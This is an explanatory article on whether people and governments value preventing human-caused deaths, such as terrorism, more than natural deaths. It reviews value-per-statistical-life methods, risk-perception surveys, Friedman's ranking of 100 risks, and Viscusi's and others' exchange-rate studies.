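# Higher public willingness to pay to prevent human-caused deaths than natural deaths

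## What the claim says and how the value of preventing a death is measured

People and governments often seem willing to spend more to prevent deaths caused by humans than deaths caused by natural hazards. Suppose a government expects a bombing to kill ten people next year and a flood to kill ten others. It can afford either stronger security at a railway station, which would prevent all ten bombing deaths, or a higher river wall, which would prevent all ten flood deaths, but not both. The number of deaths prevented gives no reason to prefer the station. If citizens would still choose the station, or would accept a larger tax for it than for the wall, they may be placing a premium on preventing human-caused deaths, meaning that they would pay extra to prevent a death because humans cause it.

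A death counts as human-caused here if human action or a human-made system causes it, whether through malice, negligence or blameless accident. A natural death results from a hazard that no person caused, such as an earthquake, a storm or most diseases. To measure how much more people would pay to prevent human-caused deaths, researchers first need a way to express how much people would pay to prevent a death of any kind.

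### The value per statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain something, here a small cut in the risk of dying. A standard worked example comes from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, where the US Environmental Protection Agency explains the measure it uses to judge regulations. Each of 100,000 people says how much he or she would pay to lower the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group, a cut of that size means one fewer death on average. If the average answer is $100, the group would together pay $10 million. Economists call this sum the value per statistical life, or VSL:

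VSL = willingness to pay ÷ cut in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

The name misleads people. Nobody in the example has put a price on anyone's life, and nobody can tell whose death the measure will prevent. EPA warns that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and at one point it proposed a drier name, the value of mortality risk. British officials call much the same quantity the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's manual for appraising public spending, defines it as the value of a small change in the risk of death and excludes emergencies and rescues from its use. That exclusion fits how people behave. When miners lie trapped underground, authorities rarely even raise the cost of reaching them, as the philosopher Jonathan Wolff observes in *What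 is the value of preventing a fatality?*

Next year's budget for preventing deaths from bombings and floods protects people nobody can yet name, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the right kind of measure for it. The grief and anger people feel after a bombing are for particular victims, so they are poor evidence of what people would have paid beforehand to prevent those deaths.

To use the figure, an agency multiplies it by the number of deaths it expects a measure to prevent, then compares the result with the cost. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, the latest value in DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). In an example from HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), a road safety measure that prevents 25 deaths would justify spending £25–38 million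 at 2002 prices. (Agencies do not always take this step. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain, as ABC News (2026) reported.)

Agencies mostly apply one figure to every cause of death. EPA (2024) accepts in its guidelines that the VSL would ideally fit the type of risk a policy reduces, but says analysts rarely have the time or money for a new estimate, so they reuse old ones. *Value of Statistical Life Analysis and Environmental Policy* (Dockins, Maguire and colleagues, 2004) reports that earlier advisers had told EPA the evidence did not support adjustments for dread (the fear a cause of death arouses beyond its probability) or for how far people choose and control a risk. Regulators remain wary of multipliers. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission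 withdrew guidance that had set the VSL for children at twice the adult figure, partly because the doubling rested on a few surveys (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies assume equal values largely because they lack data, so a uniform VSL is not evidence that the public values all deaths alike.

### Three ways of measuring

Stated preference methods infer a value from what people say or choose in a survey. Researchers typically ask, in HM Treasury's description, how much respondents would pay for a safety feature that cuts their yearly risk of death from 8 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, with everyone else's safety unchanged. Researchers can describe almost any hazard this way, including those nobody can buy protection against. But people handle small probabilities badly. Wolff notes that respondents will sometimes pay the same for a larger reduction in risk as for a smaller one.

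Because of this insensitivity to size, the calculated VSL depends heavily on the size of the risk reduction. Someone who would pay $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 and $100 for a cut of 5 in 100,000 has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $2 million by the second. A Canadian survey in Resources' *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity?* produced VSLs from about C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the risk change.

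The same habit can create a false premium. Suppose a survey asks what people would pay to cut their risk of dying in a flood by 1 in 100,000 and their risk of dying from terrorism by 1 in 200,000, and respondents answer $100 for each. The calculated VSL for terrorism is then twice the VSL for floods, even though the respondents may have had no preference between the two causes.

Revealed preference infers a value from what people or governments actually do. People who buy smoke detectors show something about what a lower risk of dying in a fire is worth to them, as do workers who demand higher pay for a dangerous job. Dockins and colleagues count 21 estimates from wage studies of this kind among the 26 behind EPA's standard VSL. Because these choices involve real money, HM Treasury tells officials to use surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is missing.

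But we can infer what people value from their actions only if we know what they believed and wanted. Wolff gives the examples of a buyer who wrongly thinks a dangerous product is safe and one who picks the safer of two cars for its image. The estimates are therefore shaky. Dockins and colleagues describe a reanalysis of American wage data in which many versions of the calculation gave risk a negative price, implying that workers accepted lower pay for more dangerous jobs.

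Job markets also offer little evidence on bombs and floods, since few workers take jobs whose main danger is either. In *Valuing risk reductions*, Scotton and Taylor include different kinds of risk in a revealed-preference study, and open with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's remark that "some deaths seem worse than others". Wages also compensate individual workers, whereas a river wall protects a whole town. The EPA Science Advisory Board agrees that people may value public and private risk reductions differently, though it judged the research too undeveloped to support an adjustment for concern about others.

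A risk-risk trade-off survey asks people how many deaths of one kind are as important to prevent as a given number of another kind, without mentioning money. Someone who considers preventing 100 deaths from terrorism as important as preventing 150 from floods equates one terrorism death with 1.5 flood deaths. This method suits people who object to putting a price on safety, and they don't have to reason about tiny probabilities. But it measures only relative value, so someone who would pay a great deal to prevent either kind of death and someone who would pay almost nothing can both answer 1.5.

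### Kinds of human cause

"Human-caused" deaths differ a great deal morally. Some are wrongful because someone violated a duty to the victims, either through malice, as a bomber does, or through negligence, as a dam owner does by skipping inspections to save money before the dam fails. A technological accident can also kill people without anyone being at fault or wronging them, as when a well-run plant installs a component with a flaw that no available test could detect.

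Many disasters have both natural and human causes. If heavy rain bursts a badly built dam, the water may drown people who would have survived below a sound one. An inquest could blame the rain, the builder or the official who approved the plans. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) similarly note that people can partly foresee and prevent so-called acts of God. Those who build on the beachfront in a hurricane zone, for example, expose themselves to far more damage than those who live inland. A survey respondent who reads the word "flood" may picture a storm or a careless water authority, and the measured premium will depend on which they picture.

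Deaths that victims cause or contribute to complicate the comparison further. Wolff reports that about two thirds of railway deaths are suicides, and he conjectures that the British industry unofficially spends less to prevent suicides and the deaths of adult trespassers than to prevent passenger deaths. If he is right, the industry applies something like a discount to certain human-caused deaths.

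### Why terrorism and hurricanes make a poor test

Comparing terrorism with natural disasters such as hurricanes changes much more than the cause of death. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that individuals have less power to protect themselves against terrorism. A family can reduce its risk from hurricanes by moving away from the coast. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, add that people may find terrorism more dreaded and ambiguous, and less voluntary and controllable, than the workplace risks behind many VSL estimates. They think these features might double the appropriate VSL. Natural causes can have these features too. A new epidemic, for example, can arouse dread, leave experts unsure of the odds and give individuals little control.

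Baseline risk, the chance that a person will die of a given cause without any new safety measure, also differs. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* puts the yearly risk of death in the United States at 1 in 480,000 for natural disasters between 1999 and 2008, and at 1 in 101,000 for terrorism in 2001, which was not a typical year.

Even a thought experiment that matches deaths and odds can fail to isolate the effect of human causation. Wolff imagines a new form of nuclear power that is exactly as likely to kill 1.5 billion people as an asteroid collision. (A VSL may not make sense at that scale.) He doubts that people would accept the risk from the plant as calmly as they accept the risk from the asteroid. But society can decline to build the plant, and the plant's profits could pay for safety, neither of which is true of an asteroid. A person could demand more protection from the plant for those reasons,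 without caring about human causation itself.

### The premium as a ratio

The premium for human-caused deaths is a ratio of two amounts:

premium = willingness to pay to prevent a human-caused death ÷ willingness to pay to prevent a natural death

A ratio of 2 means that people would pay twice as much to prevent a human-caused death, a ratio of 1 means they would pay no premium, and a ratio below 1 means they would pay less. The ratio depends heavily on which deaths are compared. In a national survey, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that Americans value preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, but about as highly as preventing a traffic death, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*. The ratio for terrorism is therefore nearly 2 when compared with natural disasters and about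 1 when compared with traffic accidents.

Traffic deaths are also human-caused, so the ratio of 1 is no evidence against a premium for human causes in general. It seems to be some evidence against a large premium for malice in particular, but it is unreliable because Americans run a far higher risk of dying in traffic, about 1 in 9,500 a year by the figures in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*. HM Treasury notes that willingness to pay for a reduction in risk tends to rise with the initial risk. Self-interest may therefore raise the value people place on road safety enough to hide a premium for malice.

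Many VSL estimates come from wages in dangerous jobs, so a study that compares terrorism deaths with the standard VSL mostly compares one kind of human-caused death with another. A ratio of 2 in such a study would not show how the value of preventing either kind compares with the value of preventing a flood death.

Official figures have also differed widely among human-caused deaths. In July 2002 a British minister told Parliament that the assessment of a train protection system had used £2.65 million per death in railway accidents, in 1997–98 prices (Hansard, 2002). Another answer that day gave his department's figure for road investments as £1.14 million, in 2000 prices (Hansard, 2002). The rail figure is more than twice the road figure, although humans build and run both systems. The minister likened the rail figure to a value that the rail industry reserved for accidents with many deaths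 or for risks close to intolerable. According to HM Treasury, surveys had produced similar values for road, rail and fire deaths, so the official gap did not simply reflect public preferences.

The claim raises three separate questions. The first is whether the premium exists, meaning that people would pay more when only the cause of death changes. The second is what explains it, which could be fear, anger at a culprit, a belief that the state owes protection from attack, or concern for the wrong done to the victim. The third is whether that explanation justifies spending more on these deaths when the same money could prevent others. A real premium could result only from vivid news coverage, which would be a poor reason to spend more. A government could also have good reason to favour some victims even if surveys found no such preference. Wolff, for example, defends higher spending on rail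 passengers on the grounds that the railway is responsible for them, regardless of what anyone would pay. A premium that makes sense for bombings might not apply to an AI catastrophe, which could result from malice, negligence or blameless accident.

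## Surveys that ask people to rate and rank many risks

In the 1970s psychologists began asking people to rate dozens of hazards, to find out why the public fears some of them far more than their death counts would suggest. The ratings show which features of a hazard are associated with a desire for more protection, and so whether human causation might be one of them, although they do not measure willingness to pay.

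### Dread and the unknown

The research grew out of a 1969 claim by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. He argued from accident statistics that, for similar benefits, people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those they do not choose, such as living with electric power. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted that the risks people put up with are the risks they find acceptable. So in 1978 they asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from home appliances to nuclear power.

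Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study and describe its steps. Some respondents gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Others scored the benefits in the same way. Everyone then said how many times safer each item would have to be, if at all, for its risk to be acceptable. Finally they rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

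- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The scales overlap a good deal. People who call a risk voluntary, for example, usually also call it well known and controllable. Factor analysis, which combines overlapping measures into a few composite ones, reduced the nine scales to two factors. In the 1978 data, the "dread" factor combined gut-level dread, the potential to kill many people at once and the certainty of death. The "unknown" factor combined newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor knowledge of the risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents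 rated nuclear power 5.97 for killing many people at once and 5.28 for dread, compared with 4.10 and 2.56 for motor vehicles.

The two factors help explain why lay people and experts disagree. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how three lay groups and a group of experts rated the riskiness of the same 30 items. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it much lower and thought X-rays, surgery and swimming were riskier than the lay groups did. For the 25 items with usable death estimates, the experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean just that. Lay scores followed annual deaths only moderately. But ratings of dread and lethality, combined with respondents' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous year, predicted the League members'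 and students' scores almost perfectly.

Part of this gap is a disagreement about facts. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, although an official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. The rest is harder to call a mistake, because someone who counts the possibility of a catastrophe as part of a technology's risk is using the word "risk" differently from someone who counts only average yearly deaths.

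This research cannot explain why people want more protection from human-made dangers, although it is often cited for that purpose. All 30 items are things people do or make, so the study does not compare them with natural hazards such as earthquakes or storms. None of the nine scales measures whether anyone is at fault, and dread is a poor substitute for fault. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents gave commercial aviation 4.49 for dread and handguns 4.36, although many people who die by handgun are murder victims and very few people who die in air crashes are. A premium based on dread alone would, if anything, be slightly higher for preventing deaths in air crashes.

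A high risk rating also does not always go with a wish for more safety. In 1978, the riskier people thought an item was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of respondents. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) When Fox-Glassman and Weber put the questions to 75 Americans online in 2013, the order of perceived risks had barely changed, but these correlations had fallen to 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest risk rating, but on average respondents wanted almost no reduction in that risk. The sample was small, and some of its averages are odd. For instance, the respondents who had rated risks wanted skiing to become 12 times safer. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a rating of riskiness as a demand for spending.

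The two factors, dread and the unknown, have lasted better. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) surveyed 382 people about 24 hazards, including new ones related to global warming and fake news. Both factors appeared again when answers were averaged across people, but they had only modest support in individuals' answers. Individuals also tended strongly to see risky things as having few benefits, which fits the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by one overall feeling.

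### Friedman's survey of 100 risks

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked people directly about government spending. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman 2019) tested two explanations for the public's seemingly lopsided priorities. Many scholars had blamed ignorance, arguing that people see terrorism on the news, overestimate how many it kills, and demand too much protection from it. The other explanation was that people know roughly what kills them but think some victims deserve more protection than others and some dangers are more the government's responsibility.

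Friedman's list of 100 risks consists of 69 causes that each killed at least about 1,000 Americans in 2015 and 31 natural disasters and possible catastrophes, such as nuclear war and asteroid collisions. He surveyed 3,000 American adults online in the summer of 2017. The sample was close to the national population in sex, race, age and region but had too many college graduates, so he weighted the responses to correct for this.

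Each respondent saw two risks drawn at random and chose between them, 60 times in all. A choice of this kind prevents people from calling everything a top priority. The comparisons covered nine questions, though no respondent answered more than four of them:

- **Priority:** on which risk should the federal government spend more money in total?
- **Marginal priority:** on which should it spend an extra $1 billion?
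- **Harm:** which did more harm to Americans last year?
- **Mortality:** which killed more Americans last year?
- **Fairness:** which is more unfair to the people it harms?
- **Responsibility:** which does the government bear more responsibility for reducing?
- **Disaster potential:** which could do more harm in a particularly disastrous year?
- **Long-term growth:** which is more likely to get worse?
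- **Worry:** which worries you more?

A risk's score on each question is the share of comparisons it won. Terrorism won 80 percent of its comparisons on priority, so its priority score is 0.80. The average score is always 0.50.

Respondents knew a good deal about what kills Americans. They chose the deadlier risk 72 percent of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. They exaggerated terrorism somewhat, ranking it 51st for deaths when official figures put it 73rd, but they exaggerated tornadoes about as much, ranking them 53rd when they were 72nd. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, revisits a famous 1978 study of such judgments and similarly concludes that the bias is in media coverage rather than in people's minds. Friedman's comparisons show only whether people have the order right, so everyone could overestimate every number and still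 get a perfect score. But as Friedman notes, a voter who thought that terrorists killed 10,000 Americans a year would still have to rank terrorism far below diabetes and air pollution.

Friedman then asked which of the other scores best predict priority. The table lists each score's correlation with priority and its coefficient in a regression, a model that estimates how priority changes with one score while the others stay the same. A coefficient of 0.41 for fairness means that a risk winning 10 more of every 100 fairness comparisons tends to win about 4 more of every 100 priority comparisons.

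| Score | Correlation with priority | Coefficient in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Responsibility | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Worry | 0.84 | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Long-term growth | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Harm | 0.58 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Disaster potential | 0.74 | −0.10 (not significant) |

Harm alone accounts for about a third of the variation in priority across the 100 risks, while harm, fairness and responsibility together account for 83 percent. Friedman concludes that priorities mainly reflect values, and reports similar results among Republicans and Democrats, men and women, and people with and without degrees.

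The conclusion seems right about terrorism but somewhat overstated in general. In the three-score model, harm has a coefficient of 0.29, well beyond what chance would produce. It drops to 0.11 only when worry, disaster potential and long-term growth are added, and each of those partly reflects how much harm people expect. The direction of influence is also uncertain because, as Friedman acknowledges, someone who already favours counterterrorism might call terrorism unfair to justify that view.

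### Where human-caused and natural risks fall

The supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* gives all 100 ranks. The selection below puts the highest priority in each group first.

| Risk | Priority | Perceived deaths | Unfairness | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack and crime** | | | | |
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 |
| Child abuse | 4 | 29 | 1 | 14 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 85 | 9 | 5 |
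| Homicides | 15 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| **Accidents** | | | | |
| Drunk driving | 23 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| Chemical spills | 25 | 77 | 20 | 8 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Nuclear meltdowns | 49 | 94 | 29 | 9 |
| Workplace accidents | 58 | 40 | 63 | 41 |
| **Natural disasters** | | | | |
| Floods | 47 | 47 | 31 | 45 |
| Hurricanes | 78 | 62 | 57 | 96 |
| Earthquakes | 83 | 80 | 47 | 81 |
| Tornadoes | 84 | 53 | 41 | 97 |
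| **Disease** | | | | |
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 3 | 17 | 36 |
| Pandemics and plagues | 37 | 82 | 15 | 19 |
| **New technology** | | | | |
| Cyberattacks | 17 | 90 | 34 | 4 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 96 | 93 | 69 |
| Nanotechnology | 89 | 92 | 99 | 61 |

Attacks and violent crime rank far above most natural disasters, as a premium for human-caused deaths would predict. But human causation alone does not earn a high rank. The top two risks are diseases, and bicycle accidents are 96th. Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology are wholly human-made and sit near the bottom, only a little above asteroid collisions at 97th. (The respondents answered more than five years before the release of ChatGPT, and the item read simply "artificial intelligence", so the rank is a poor guide to what people now think about an AI catastrophe.)

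Terrorism and tornadoes make a revealing pair, because respondents thought they killed about equally many Americans and official figures agree. Yet terrorism won 80 percent of its priority comparisons and tornadoes only 31 percent, a gap of 0.49. Friedman's three-score model makes it possible to see roughly where the gap comes from. Terrorism scored 0.84 for fairness and tornadoes 0.53. For responsibility the scores were 0.85 and 0.21. Multiplying each difference by its coefficient gives:

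fairness: 0.48 × (0.84 − 0.53) ≈ 0.15

responsibility: 0.37 × (0.85 − 0.21) ≈ 0.24

So the view that the government is responsible for dealing with terrorism contributes more to the predicted gap than the view that terrorism wrongs its victims. People may hold the government less responsible for tornadoes because no government can stop one. The ratings for floods support this explanation. Floods are also natural, but governments can build river walls, and floods scored 0.53 for responsibility and 0.54 for priority, well above tornadoes on both.

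Biological terrorism and pandemics make a closer comparison for testing the effect of human causation. Respondents gave the two nearly the same scores for harm and for deaths, and both can spread disease through a whole population. Biological terrorism scored 0.68 for priority and pandemics scored 0.59, a gap less than a fifth as large as the one between terrorism and tornadoes. The test is imperfect, because respondents worried more about biological terrorism and thought it more likely to get worse. Even so, it suggests that most of the gap between terrorism and tornadoes comes from differences other than the presence of an attacker.

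Negligence seems to matter too. Respondents correctly thought that drunk driving killed somewhat fewer people than car accidents in general, but gave it higher priority (0.64 against 0.54). Humans cause both kinds of death, but a drunk driver has plainly done wrong. Respondents ranked drunk driving 6th for unfairness and car accidents 25th.

In a follow-up survey, Friedman asked 500 people to explain their choices about fairness and responsibility. When respondents called a risk unfair, their most common main reason, given for 21 percent of comparisons, was that victims cannot control their exposure to it. For 10 percent, the main reason was that someone inflicts the harm deliberately. That figure understates how much malice matters where it is present, because only a small minority of the 100 risks involve an attacker. But lack of control applies to earthquakes as well as bombs, so a high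 unfairness score does not by itself show that respondents blamed a culprit.

Friedman also ran a second version of the model, using each respondent's individual choices instead of averages. With the other scores held constant, violent risks got no extra priority for being violent, while natural disasters had about 22 percent lower odds of winning a priority comparison. This is the closest thing in his data to a penalty for natural causes, but it could also reflect a belief that money does little good against hurricanes. Friedman did not ask about cost-effectiveness because he thought respondents could not separate it from priority.

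None of these scores yields a ratio for the premium. A score measures how often a risk wins a comparison, not by how much, so dividing terrorism's 0.80 by the tornado score of 0.31 does not give a premium of 2.6. If everyone thought terrorism deserved one dollar more than every other risk, it would win every comparison and score 1.00. The priority question also concerns whole budgets. Cancer comes first partly because it kills so many people, so its rank does not show how much people value preventing one cancer death. Similarly, a respondent could give the extra $1 billion to counterterrorism because he expects it to save more lives there, while valuing every life equally.

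### Worry and probability

An older study, *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2000), appears to contradict Friedman. The researchers sent questionnaires to 122 experts, all members of the Society for Risk Analysis, and put similar questions to 150 non-experts online. They asked respondents how strongly they wanted action from the government and from individuals, how bad each risk was, how many people it affected, how much they worried about it, and how likely it was to strike them and others. People who worried more wanted more action, and people who thought the risks more probable worried more. Experts gave lower probabilities than non-experts. Worry and probability also largely explained why the same person wanted action on some risks more than on others. Baron and colleagues found the same pattern among 91 other non-experts, some of whom they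 interviewed.

The two studies' findings on worry are closer than they appear. In Friedman's data, worry has the highest correlation with priority of any score in the model, 0.84. Its weight is much smaller in the regression because it overlaps so heavily with fairness and disaster potential that the model can hardly separate their effects. In his analysis of individual choices, worry again has a clear effect, though a smaller one than fairness or responsibility.

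The two studies differ on where the worry comes from. Baron and colleagues trace it largely to probability, while in Friedman's data it correlates at 0.80 with unfairness and only 0.56 with perceived deaths. This difference is probably due partly to the questions. Baron and colleagues asked about personal as well as government action, and people deciding how to protect themselves have good reason to think about their own odds. Friedman asked only about federal spending, where ideas about fairness and the proper role of government can matter more. His question is more relevant to a premium that governments would apply to public budgets. But neither study changed the cause of a death while keeping everything else the same, so neither can show whether people worry about a risk because they think it is unfair or call it unfair because they worry about it.

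Worry also affects how much people offer to pay. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) studied willingness to pay for insurance against unlikely losses. When people were unsure of the odds, worry affected their offers much more than the probability they had in mind, and making the loss a thousand times more likely hardly changed what they would pay. Insurance covers losses rather than preventing deaths, so the result may not fully apply here. But if it does, a survey that finds people willing to pay twice as much to prevent a terrorism death may be measuring how much terrorism worries them, regardless of what they think its victims are owed.

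## Surveys that put an exchange rate or a price on deaths by cause

Friedman's respondents could only say which of two risks deserved more money. Other surveys measure the preference as a ratio, using either an exchange rate between deaths from different causes or a price for each kind of death.

### Terrorism, traffic and natural disasters

Viscusi's national survey bears most directly on the premium, because it covers both terrorism and natural disasters. According to Robinson and colleagues, the 1,108 respondents first read a reminder of how many people died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. They then chose between two policies that cost the same, one preventing some number of terrorism deaths and the other some number of traffic deaths. In a parallel series of choices, natural disasters replaced terrorism. Respondents never compared terrorism with natural disasters directly, so the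 two have to be compared through traffic deaths.

Suppose a respondent would rather prevent 100 traffic deaths than 90 terrorism deaths, but would rather prevent 110 terrorism deaths than 100 traffic deaths. She values preventing the two kinds of death about equally. Suppose she would also rather prevent 100 traffic deaths than 180 natural-disaster deaths, but switches when the number of disaster deaths reaches 220. She then values preventing 200 disaster deaths about as much as preventing 100 traffic deaths, so her exchange rate is about two natural-disaster deaths per terrorism death.

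Real respondents are less consistent, so Viscusi estimated the exchange rates with a random utility model. It assumes that people choose the policy they value more, but that their choices also contain a random element:

value of a policy = weight for the cause × deaths prevented + random element

The estimated weights best fit all respondents' choices, and dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. On average, respondents valued preventing one terrorism death as much as preventing almost two natural disaster deaths or about one traffic death.

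The average conceals a good deal of variation. In one version of the model, the weight for terrorism was 0.0119 among people who wanted the government to help victims of future attacks and 0.0094 among everyone else. The weight for natural disasters was 0.0081 among people who had experienced a hurricane and 0.0059 among everyone else. Dividing these weights gives four different ratios of terrorism to natural disasters:

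| | No experience of a hurricane | Experience of a hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Wants government help for terrorism victims | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Does not | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The premium is smaller among people who have been through a hurricane. Part of it may therefore arise because disasters seem remote to everyone else, although people in hurricane-prone areas also have more to gain from protection.

Self-interest could explain the whole result, so Viscusi asked respondents how their own risks compared with the average and added their answers to the model. City dwellers put extra weight on terrorism deaths only in versions of the model that left these answers out, which suggests they were thinking partly of their own safety. But the ratio was still almost 2 after the adjustment. According to Vanderbilt Law School, even people who faced little risk from terrorism valued preventing terrorism deaths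 much more highly than preventing disaster deaths.

The adjustment is only partial, because people who think their risk from every cause is average still face a far higher risk from traffic accidents than from terrorism. But self-interest is less likely to explain the gap between terrorism and natural disasters, since both pose very small risks to most Americans.

### A premium on terrorism or a discount on disasters

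"Almost twice as much" sounds like a premium for terrorism. The same numbers describe a discount on natural disasters equally well, depending on which cause serves as the yardstick:

| Cause of death | Value if a natural-disaster death counts as 1 | Value if a traffic death counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | about 2 | about 1 |
| Traffic | about 2 | 1 |
| Natural disaster | 1 | about 0.5 |

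The trade-offs give no reason to prefer traffic deaths or natural-disaster deaths as the baseline, but the choice greatly affects the dollar values. An agency that values a traffic death at $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's current figure, would also value a terrorism death at about $14.2 million and a natural-disaster death at about $7.1 million. It would get $28.4 million for a terrorism death only if it applied the $14.2 million to natural-disaster deaths instead. That is hard to defend, because the wage studies behind the standard VSL concern deaths at work, and Robinson and colleagues note that transport accidents account for 43 percent of those. The standard figure is therefore much closer to a value for traffic deaths than to a value for flood deaths.

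Viscusi thinks that people dread terrorism and feel unable to control it, which would support a premium on preventing terrorism deaths. But Vanderbilt Law School also reports his view that public support for disaster victims is limited by how far people identify with them and by moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will cover the losses. A respondent who thinks that flood victims should not have built on the coast is discounting those victims' deaths, whatever he thinks about deaths that humans cause. If that explains the discount, it should disappear for natural hazards where victims can't be blamed for their exposure.

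### Pandemics and environmental disasters

A pandemic is a natural hazard of that kind, since people don't bring one on themselves by building their houses in risky places. In *Catastrophic Risk* (2020), Pike, Shogren, Viscusi and colleagues used Viscusi's method to compare pandemic deaths with deaths from terrorism and from environmental disasters, such as the Bhopal chemical leak and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They surveyed 321 Americans online in July 2013 and another 357 in early 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

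In 2013, respondents valued preventing one terrorism death as much as preventing nearly 1.5 pandemic deaths, and preventing one environmental-disaster death as much as preventing 2 pandemic deaths. They therefore valued preventing either kind of human-caused death more than preventing a natural one, and moral hazard cannot explain the difference.

However, respondents valued preventing an environmental-disaster death about a third more than preventing a terrorism death (a ratio of 2 versus 1.5), even though terrorism is malicious. They may have valued the environment as well as the lives, because a policy that prevents an oil spill also protects the coastline. Pike and colleagues add that respondents may have confused environmental disasters with natural ones, such as Hurricane Katrina. If many did, the ratio of 2 is not purely a premium for human causes.

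The pandemic risks also extended to other countries, while the other two concerned only the United States, so respondents who care more about Americans had a reason to put pandemics last. Pike and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. They argue that people value the deaths equally but think pandemics are less likely to kill. But the question fixed the number of deaths each policy would prevent, so this explanation works only if respondents disbelieved the number for pandemics or were thinking about their own chances of dying instead.

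The Ebola outbreak hardly changed the answers, despite heavy news coverage. Pike and colleagues start from a VSL of $9.4 million for a traffic death and calculate a VSL for pandemics of about $4.0 million before the outbreak and $4.4 million after it. Different people answered the two surveys, so a rise of 10 percent could easily be noise. By the same arithmetic, the 2013 ratios imply about $6 million for a terrorism death and $8 million for an environmental-disaster death. Traffic deaths again have a higher value than deaths from any kind of rare catastrophe. This looks at least as much like a discount for remote risks as a premium for human causes.

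### The case for doubling the value for terrorism

Robinson and colleagues did their review partly for US Customs and Border Protection, which needed a way to value deaths that its security rules might prevent. They recommended a standard VSL of $6.5 million in 2008 dollars, and they think the value for terrorism deaths could be twice that, or $13 million. A rule that cost $650 million a year would have to prevent 100 deaths a year to justify its cost at the standard value, but only 50 at the doubled value.

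The basis for doubling is weak. Only one of the 15 surveys in the review, Viscusi's, is about terrorism. Its respondents valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, which gives no reason to raise a VSL based on workplace accidents. The factor of two comes from other comparisons. In Sweden, for example, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that people valued safety twice as highly in the air as in a taxi, and in Taiwan Hammitt and Liu found that people valued reducing risks from air pollution twice as highly as reducing those from drinking water. Humans fly the planes, drive the taxis and cause much of the pollution, so neither result shows a premium for human causes.

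Three of the surveys concern ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves. The odds of a terrorist attack are highly ambiguous because attacks are rare and attackers adapt, but the odds of a natural hazard such as a new epidemic can be just as ambiguous. Riddel and Shaw found that doubling the ambiguity about the transport of nuclear waste raised the compensation people wanted by about 75 percent. Shogren found that people would pay 1.3 to 2 times as much to avoid food poisoning when the odds were ambiguous, but most of these differences could have arisen by chance.

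Robinson and colleagues set aside the two studies with the largest ratios because respondents in both seemed to ignore the size of the risks. From the rest, whose ratios ran up to roughly two, they concluded that the value for terrorism could be higher, "perhaps by a factor of two at most", and they call for more research before anyone relies on that figure. Mueller and Stewart, who assess whether counterterrorism spending is worth its cost, are less careful and cite the review as suggesting that lives lost to terrorism "should be valued at twice that amount". The only direct measurement supports no increase, though an agency could reasonably use a doubled value to test how sensitive its conclusions are.

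### Rail crashes and fires in Britain

Passengers cannot control a train, crashes kill many people at once, and a company is usually answerable. If the public wants extra protection from failures of technology, it should therefore value preventing rail deaths more than preventing road deaths. In an early British survey by Jones-Lee and Loomes, which Robinson and colleagues include in their review, respondents valued preventing a rail death 50 percent more than preventing a road death. They placed no extra value on preventing large accidents rather than small ones.

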